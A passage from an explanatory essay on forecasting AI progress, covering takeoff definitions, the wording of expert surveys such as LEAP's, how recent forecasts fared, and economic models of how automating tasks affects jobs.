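A loop of this kind doesn't guarantee acceleration. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation's help cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The intervals are then 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and add up to less than 48 months however many generations follow. In practice, some other limit would stop the intervals from shrinking indefinitely. Now suppose that each generation also requires a third more research than the last, because the easy ideas are gone. Three-quarters of four-thirds is one,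 so every generation still takes 12 months, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a specific acceleration, a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress. It measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The formal question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

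Eight AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Neither group thought that AI beating people on day-long research tasks would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. With so few participants, the percentages could easily have been different, but the definition is useful because it is demanding and specifies what has to speed up.

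By late 2026 there was evidence of a smaller acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR researchers spent eleven weeks there studying internal data. They concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but were very uncertain about that figure.

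Whether a doubling counts as fast depends on the threshold. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's warning threshold is AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's central estimate puts the company's pace at about that threshold, but below the threefold increase in the pilot survey. The comparison is rough because METR used scores on tests at Anthropic rather than effective compute.

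The cause is also disputed. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that appears to attribute much of it to increased spending and other inputs. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better evidence.

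One company can speed up without the whole field doing so. OpenAI tracks frontier models with its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that this version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate from late 2024. The newer rate is about 17% higher, which is much less than double.

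### Takeoff and the economy

Older definitions of slow and fast concern *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from some lower level of ability or impact to a much higher one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human-level general ability to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A transition that took eighteen months would therefore be moderate rather than fast. Bostrom's concern was how much time people would have to respond.

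Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If output is flat for three years and doubles in the fourth, it has doubled in four years, but only because of the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still feel fast to anyone living through it. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, whereas doubling it in four years takes 19% a year. Christiano's test is whether a period of extraordinary growth comes before a period of even faster growth. In a slow takeoff, systems well short of superintelligence already transform the economy, so the transformation comes earlier than in a fast one.

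Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting the tasks by their economic value. "Readily" means that companies could profitably use AI for the task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. His test measures capability, so AI can meet it before companies change anything, while Christiano's test requires actual economic output.

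Davidson measures how long AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and Bostrom measures how long it takes to go from human level to superintelligence. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so the first could last twenty years and the second a week. Davidson would then call the first period long and Bostrom would call the second fast, without contradicting each other.

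The experts and superforecasters in the pilot survey also disagreed on economic questions. The experts gave a median probability above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when assuming a threefold acceleration in AI progress, but a gap remained.

### One decade, judged by each criterion

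In a hypothetical decade, AI starts with a one-hour time horizon on software tasks. For three years the horizon doubles every four months and reaches 512 hours. Then chips run short and each doubling takes 21 months, so the horizon doubles only four more times in the remaining seven years, to 8,192 hours, or about four work-years. Over the decade, the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate rises from 20% to 85%. Hospitals, courts and building firms adopt AI slowly, so world output grows by 3% a year for six years and by 5% a year for the last four.

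| Criterion | What happens in this invented decade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Level | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but not experts at virtually all of them | The middle UK trajectory |
| Rate | The time horizon grows more than 8,000-fold | Fast |
| Acceleration | The doubling time lengthens from 4 to 21 months | None; progress slows |
| Feedback | AI does most AI research by the end, but lacks the chips to speed it up | Present, without acceleration |
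| Davidson's span | AI still can't do 15% of cognitive tasks after ten years | Slow |
| World output | Grows by 45% and never doubles | Slow; neither of Christiano's doublings occurs |

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human-level ability across the board, so in this scenario takeoff has not begun. Software engineers would remember the decade as a revolution, even though it might barely show in the growth figures.

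The two could also have disagreed badly at the end of the third year, when the engineer could cite nine doublings in a row. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached more than a billion hours, or over half a million work-years, by the end of the decade, instead of four work-years.

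## What forecasters expect, and how the survey's wording affects the answers

When LEAP's panelists first answered the scenario question in the summer of 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, 28% to choose "slow", and about half to choose "moderate". These figures are forecasts of how the panel will vote, but Murphy and colleagues originally published them as the chance that each scenario would come true.

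### A share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard used an election to explain the difference. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean Biden has a 55% chance of winning. The chance might be 70% or 90%, and nobody can work it out from the vote share alone.

Suppose a LEAP panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90 of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 will choose it even if it doesn't, because some panelists are easily impressed. She expects the vote to be either 90 or 20 but has to give a single number, so her best answer depends on how the institute penalises errors.

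If the penalty is the square of the error, she should give the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

$$0.23 \times 90 + 0.77 \times 20 = 36.1$$

If the penalty is the size of the error, she should answer 20. Each point she adds above 20 makes her error a point larger in 77% of cases and a point smaller in 23%. LEAP uses squared errors, so she should answer 36. Anyone who read that as a probability would overstate her belief by more than half.

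Going from the published vote share back to a probability is harder still. If $v$ is the expected share of votes for "rapid", $a$ the share if progress is rapid and $b$ the share if it isn't, then the probability of rapid progress is

$$p = \frac{v - b}{a - b}$$

If $v$ is 23%, a panelist who expects shares of 90% and 20% must give rapid progress a probability of about 4%, while one who expects 80% and 5% must give it 24%. LEAP didn't ask for $a$ or $b$, so the average answer of 23% is compatible with either probability.

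All this assumes that panelists did the arithmetic, which titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought unlikely. The question is three and a half pages long with the scenario texts included, and it ends without a reminder that panelists are predicting votes. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it. Nobody knows how many panelists made the same mistake, but if most did, the 23% is close to a probability.

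### What the institute corrected and what it defended

Bouchard's first complaint was that the published figures left out the words "best matching", although panelists were only choosing the closest scenario. The institute quickly accepted this.

The vote-share problem took longer to resolve. Bouchard pointed it out on 20 November 2025, and titotal then raised it with the institute. The question had been worded in three incompatible ways. The report's main text treated the answers as the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote treated them as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose it. By 2 December the institute had reworded both the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose "rapid".

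The institute defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A plain probability would then be impossible to score, but votes could still be counted. Ezra Karger, who spoke for the institute along with Connacher Murphy, also described a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. That panelist's own verdict would be uninformative, but he might still predict his colleagues' verdicts well.

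titotal thought these points reasonable but replied that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Someone else may give the same answer because they think panelists choose at random. titotal would have asked each person how likely the scenarios are, which one the panel will most often choose, and how many panelists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. The last two answers can be scored, and the first is what most readers want to know.

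Karger also objected to calling the error important, since the report had five main findings and each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid. But only a few of its 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and this one came closest to the question of whether AI will soon transform the world.

### What people answer when asked for a probability

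Karger and colleagues worded the question differently in their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. The panelist in the example above would now answer 23%, her real belief, because "rapid" would be the most common choice with 90 votes but not with 20. Her answer would still depend on how accurate she expected the panel to be. If she thought it had a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, whether or not progress was rapid, she would have to answer 28%.

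The table gives the average probability in each group.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

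The surveys behind LEAP's 23% and the economists' 14% differed in respondents and timing as well as wording, so wording alone may not explain the gap. In February 2026 LEAP's panel answered an abridged version of the new survey, which allows a fairer comparison. Even with similar questions, the median LEAP expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, while the median expert in the other sample gave it 10%.

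Part of the reason may be that economists made up 57% of the experts in the new study and only 23% of those in LEAP. That can't fully explain the gap, because the median economist also gave 20% in LEAP and 10% in the new study. LEAP recruited economists who work on AI, whereas the new study included specialists in economic growth and technological change more broadly. All of LEAP's answers also came in February and early March, when people had seen several more months of progress than those who answered in October. Karger and colleagues treat the gap as early evidence that expectations were speeding up, but they can't rule out that the difference in samples explains it.

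Their respondents had also read LEAP's preliminary averages (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid) before answering. If reading those averages influenced the respondents, it probably made the gap between their answers and LEAP's smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### No option below "slow"

Bouchard's main objection was that the lowest option on the form could have raised all the answers through anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to drift towards the first number or example they see. If that option already includes robots that unload dishwashers, a panelist may take it as the least that any sensible person expects. Bouchard personally gave the capabilities in the slow scenario less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

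Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the same institute as evidence that wording can greatly affect the answers. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

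Murphy replied that this example mostly shows how hard it is to measure beliefs about very small probabilities. The scenario question doesn't involve such small probabilities. He also defended having only three scenarios, saying that more would tire panelists and make their answers worse. He added that LEAP was running experiments on wording and had other questions that covered a wider range of outcomes.

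One of those other questions gives some indirect evidence that the panel did not expect AI to stagnate. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts who expected stagnation could have chosen a low level, but the panel's average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 was 7.86 in 2025, close to electricity. The same people raised it to 8.06 in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

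That doesn't settle how much anchoring there was, because the Richter question is about impact in 2040, not capability in 2030. Bouchard is right that nobody can measure the bias from a single version of a question. To measure it, the institute would have to give half the panel a version whose lowest scenario is stagnation and compare the two sets of answers.

### Tasks or occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, made such a comparison for longer-range forecasts. The researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at all work. Their median date was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

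The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation is largely made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do most of any occupation. Murphy, replying to Bouchard, thought it reasonable to dispute whether doing all the tasks amounts to doing all the occupations. He has a point, since jobs also include duties such as answering for failures. But the survey's instructions excluded slow adoption and work in which being human is an advantage in itself, and accountability alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seven decades.

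A more likely explanation is that "tasks" suggests a list of exercises that machines might master one after another, while "occupations" brings to mind particular people, such as a surgeon or a head teacher, and all the awkward situations they deal with in a week. If so, many researchers had no settled date in mind, and the wording influenced their answers. It is therefore better to quote both 2047 and 2116 as the experts' dates for full automation than to quote 2047 alone.

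### Growth and jobs if progress is rapid

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the US economy in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast | No scenario assumed | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
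| Growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61% | 59% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% |

These numbers are modest for a scenario in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. Karger and colleagues note that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001. No group of respondents forecast growth near the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists expected modest growth mainly because of delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and AI also needs power plants, chips and data centres that take years to build.

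The unemployment rate understates the expected effect on jobs, because it doesn't count people who give up looking for work. Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026. The median economist expects it to fall by 2050 to 59.2% if AI progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing, and to 55% if progress is rapid. In an adult population of about 270 million, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people. The paper rounds this to 10 million lost jobs.

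AI industry and policy experts expected more growth under the rapid scenario, 5.3% a year by 2050. LEAP's experts gave a similar figure in the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 5% growth across the advanced economies in 2050 if progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

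Why do these forecasts differ so much from one person to the next? Cunningham (2025) had argued that people mainly disagree about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They divided the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts:

- 84% was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.
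- 16% was disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario.
- Only 0.3% was disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about the outcome within a given scenario rose to 40% of the variation, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are still accounted for only 0.2%.

This is good evidence about the economists in the sample, but the result depends on their expecting AI to have little effect on growth. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall growth forecasts are 2.5% and 2.6%, so their disagreement about AI barely affects the forecasts. If both believed that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same disagreement would produce forecasts of 4.3% and 7.9%. Cunningham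 could therefore still be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, and the paper acknowledges that its sample may not represent them.

The scenarios' vagueness also makes the result harder to interpret. Two people who both assume rapid progress may picture different machines, so their disagreement about AI looks like one about economics. The written explanations suggest that this problem was limited, because people who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, imagining better software and worse robots than it described.

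### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2030 yet, but some shorter-range ones have already come due, and most of those were too low.

In late 2025 LEAP's panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model reached the 2030 forecast about five years early. But the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

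The panel's forecasts of time horizons were little better. In April and May 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a quarter of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, the models that reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November would have an 80% horizon between five and seven hours. The median expert had given an 8-hour horizon only an even chance of being reached by 2030.

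Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, have a more mixed record. Participants in an AI Digest survey expected a top score of 40% for 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, were too low. In 2026, FrontierMath scores rose far faster than expected. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September. Both of Todd's figures probably refer to Tier 4, a separate set of the benchmark's hardest problems, since the top score in the 2025 survey was already above 32%.

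In between, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model can't score well on a problem whose official answer is wrong, but this explains only part of the miss. If 42% of Tier 4 problems also had errors and AI had failed all of them, solving 94% of the rest would still have given it a score of about 55%.

Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts finds that most groups were too cautious about AI in areas well beyond mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts were also too cautious, but less so, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. These results suggest that the low probabilities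 for rapid progress may be too low, at least for software and research. They are weaker evidence that household robots will arrive by 2030, because none of them involves a robot moving around a home.

The forecasters' most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Sceptics on the panel pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and argued that AI could apply known techniques but not produce the new concepts a proof would need. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

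A single event doesn't discredit a forecast of 10%, since events given that probability should happen about one time in ten. It is stronger evidence against the sceptics' reasoning than against their forecast, because they had argued that AI of the current kind couldn't contribute at this level at all.

Even here, how accurate the forecasters were depends on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks about an AI system "operating independently" whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described guiding Claude's approach until near the end. The proof is therefore clearly the kind of help LEAP asked about, but it may not count as the independent solution the Metaculus forecasters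 were predicting.

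## Why automating a job's tasks differs from replacing the worker

AI that can do every task listed for a job may still be unable to do the job, because written task lists leave a lot out. Many arguments that AI will replace workers treat an occupation as a set of tasks and conclude that AI that can do all of them can do the job. That would follow if the set were complete, but in practice people rely on these written lists.

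The usual list of job tasks is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It has 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations, an average of about 18.5 each (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). O*NET records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had to assume that all tasks within an occupation take equally long to convert those frequencies into shares of working time. Half of an occupation's listed tasks could therefore take up a tenth of its working hours or nine-tenths.

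The engineer who writes booking software for clinics also does work that no list of tasks includes. On Monday morning she has a reminder feature to finish, a bug to fix and a clinic on the phone whose bookings have disappeared, and she decides to leave the feature until Wednesday. She remembers, though nobody wrote it down, that one large clinic turned off its reminders after a complaint. If she gives part of the work to a colleague or to AI, she has to explain it and check the result. If the bookings can't be recovered, somebody has to take responsibility for the loss.

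Researchers built a tool based on CheXpert to read scans like a radiologist, but according to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), it could not process the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use to interpret scans. Doctors also used the tool badly. They often overrode its confident predictions, and when it was uncertain, they often deferred to its guess over their own better judgement.

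Someone defending the premise can reply that choosing priorities and remembering context are tasks too, and add them to the list. That is mostly right, but the evidence then has to cover the added tasks, and nobody has tested AI on them.

Responsibility is harder to add to AI. In *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes a building contract that sets a completion date but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so a manager decides. AI might suggest an equally good answer, but Garicano argues that whoever decides must also be someone the others can sue, dismiss or blame. Better reasoning would not give AI that standing. Garicano accepts that courts and company law could in principle, but they have not done so.

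### How economists came to count tasks

The modern practice of analysing jobs as sets of tasks comes largely from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They argued that computers substitute for people in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement people in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. Much of the change in tasks took place within occupations that kept their names, and they found that it explained more than half of the computer-driven shift in demand towards college graduates.

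In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 whole occupations and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at high risk. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Their task-based approach lowers the share at high risk to 9–14% across the OECD's mostly rich countries, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026).

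Two studies can use the same assumptions about what computers can do and still produce such a gap because their methods differ. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers and bookkeeping counts as a high-risk occupation. A study that rates whole occupations would put all 100 at high risk. If 85 of them also negotiate with suppliers or train new staff, a study that looks at each person's tasks might put only 15 at high risk.

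Neither figure forecasts job losses, and neither do the newer measures of "exposure" to AI. The best-known estimate, from 2023, is that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time a person needs for it. A worker whose tasks are all exposed could therefore still do all of them, but in half the time.

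### How employment depends on demand

Even when AI completely takes over part of the work, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. A simple model gives the exact relationship.

Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the work at no cost. Each unit of output then needs only $1-s$ of the labour it used to need. If labour is the only other cost and prices follow costs, the price also falls to $1-s$ of its old level. Let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price: when the price falls by 1%, sales rise by about $\varepsilon$%. Sales grow by a factor of $(1-s)^{-\varepsilon}$, and employment is sales multiplied by the labour in each unit:

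$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = (1-s)^{-\varepsilon} \times (1-s) = (1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

| Response of demand to price | AI does half the work | AI does 90% | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Proportional ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong ($\varepsilon = 2$) | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The last column needs a separate argument because the formula fails at $s = 1$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more. The price reaches zero, and demand in the model becomes infinite. Real customers want a finite amount even of something free, and producing that amount takes no labour, so employment is zero however strongly demand responds.

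AI took over 40% of the work of the booking company's ten engineers. If clinics buy no more software than before, the company needs only six engineers. It needs all ten if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and nearly 17 if $\varepsilon$ is 2.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%, as Gans recounts in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In this model, everyone can do so only if customers buy ten times as much. Clinics might buy twice as much software if it were cheaper, but ten times as much is harder to believe.

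If demand for a product has a limit, automation can raise employment at first and later reduce it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 but customers never want more than five times what they buy today. Employment rises to 2.2 times its starting level by the time AI does 55% of the work. It then falls back to its starting level when AI does 80%, and to half that level at 90%. Anyone who studied only the period of rising employment would be misled into concluding that automation creates jobs.

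The model makes the strong assumptions that AI is free, wages stay the same, no new tasks appear, and the remaining workers can move freely among the remaining tasks. It also assumes that labour is the only other cost, which greatly affects the result. If labour is only half of a company's costs, automating half of the labour lowers the price by 25% rather than 50%. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, sales then rise by 78% and employment falls by 11%, whereas in the simple model employment doubles. Prices also may not fall with costs, since a company without competitors could keep its old price, sell the same amount and dismiss half of its staff.

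Bank tellers are the usual example of automation that did not destroy jobs. From the 1970s, cash machines took over much of the work of handing out money in American banks. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Gans takes this as a reminder that reorganised work and growing demand often happen together.

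The number of tellers then fell to roughly 350,000 by the early 2020s, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Phone apps removed much of the reason for going to a branch, even though they couldn't do everything a teller does. The model leaves out this kind of job loss, in which the tasks that machines can't do disappear along with the service they belonged to.

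### Bottlenecks and accumulating errors

The employment model also treats tasks as separate, so automating one doesn't change the value of the others. But in many jobs, one badly done task spoils the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI.

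In their model, a worker divides $h$ hours among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, $a$. Output is the product of all the qualities. With the time spread evenly, output is

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

Now a machine does $k$ of the tasks at a fixed quality $\theta$, and the worker spreads the same hours over the others. Output becomes

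$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

If a worker does four tasks at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, output is also 1. When a machine takes over one task and does it equally well, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. This raises their quality to 4/3 and output to $(4/3)^3$, or about 2.4. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain the focus mechanism. Output would stay above its old level as long as the machine's quality was above about 0.42. At a quality of 0.1, output would fall by about three-quarters, even with the worker's improvement on the other tasks.

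The tasks left to people are then bottlenecks, and become more valuable as machines take over the others. David Autor similarly argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that making one link in a chain more reliable raises the value of improving the rest. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that measures that simply add up exposed tasks overstate displacement.

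The size of the income gain depends on the generous assumption that quality keeps growing in proportion to time. A lawyer with twice as long to think about strategy may do a better job, but probably not twice as good a one. The model also shows that a worker can become more productive, but this doesn't guarantee more jobs, which still depend on demand.

A similar multiplication explains why AI that is good at every step can be bad at the whole job. If a job has twenty steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all twenty right is

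$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To finish the whole job correctly 95% of the time, AI would need to get 99.7% of the steps right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If AI repairs half of its own mistakes, its chance of finishing the job correctly rises to 60%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. Better self-checking could therefore allow AI that now fails at most long jobs to complete most of them, even if it made as many initial mistakes as before.

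The last few percentage points of accuracy tend to be expensive. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching the accuracy needed for each of 420 computer vision tasks, such as inspecting images. Good performance was often cheap, but near-perfect performance could cost orders of magnitude more. For a typical firm acting alone, it made economic sense to automate work that accounted for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. The share was much higher when one supplier spread the development cost over the whole economy. General-purpose models are closer to this case, so 11% probably underestimates how much work it would make sense to automate with them.

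### Why AI also gets steps that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why people may not keep everything they do better than AI, even though bottlenecks suggest they will. Work often consists of steps in a fixed order, and each time it passes from AI to a person, somebody has to check it. If AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, a person only has to check the final result.

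Their example is a data scientist who fetches data, builds an analysis and drafts a report. To use invented numbers, suppose AI succeeds 95% of the time at fetching data and at drafting reports, but only 60% of the time at building the analysis. A person takes an hour to check each result, and if it is wrong, AI tries again at no cost and a person checks again. A person could build the analysis without AI in 90 minutes.

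Looking at the analysis alone, the company should leave it to the person. AI would need an average of 1.67 attempts, each with an hour's check, which makes 100 minutes of human time. But the comparison changes when the company considers all three steps:

- If a person builds the analysis between two AI steps, the work takes about 216 minutes of human time: 90 for the analysis and 63 for checking each of the AI steps.
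- If AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds 54% of the time, and the checks take about 111 minutes on average.

The company gives AI the whole chain of steps, including the one the person does better, because the extra failures cost less than the extra checks would.

In the same example, gradual improvements in AI could lead to an abrupt reorganisation of the team. If AI succeeded at the analysis only 10% of the time, the company would keep the person on it, and it would do the same at 20% or 30%. At about 31%, the chain would become cheaper and the person would lose the step.

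Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by comparing what AI can do, what people use it for, and the order of steps in different workflows. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. When the steps AI could do were scattered through a workflow, it did fewer of them. A language model worked out some of the sequences, but the researchers found the same patterns in business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. These are correlations, so other differences between workflows could explain part of them.

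Chaining relies on a final check that catches earlier mistakes. A polished report can contain data from the wrong year without any visible sign of the error, and a reviewer who has to trace every number back to its source saves little time. How much a difficult step protects a worker therefore depends partly on how easily a reviewer can tell from the finished work that the step went wrong.

### Weak and strong bundles

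A company can give AI part of a job only if it can separate that part from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle when its tasks are cheap to separate and a strong bundle when they are expensive to separate. AI takes over a task in a weak bundle, which narrows the job, while in a strong bundle it helps with the task but the worker still provides the whole service.

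Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could easily separate booking a flight from the rest of the service. Garicano reports that employment at US travel agencies is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved towards planning and luxury trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Those earnings alone would suggest that the internet was good for travel agents, but they leave out the jobs that were lost.

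Accountants seem to have a stronger bundle. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. About a decade later, as Garicano notes, the United States had 1.6 million of them, and government statisticians expected that number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants also apply tax law to particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on. Accountants' continued employment counts against Frey and Osborne's method, but it doesn't prove that the bundle protects them, because many firms might not yet have adopted the technology.

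Garicano gives three reasons why tasks may be hard to separate:

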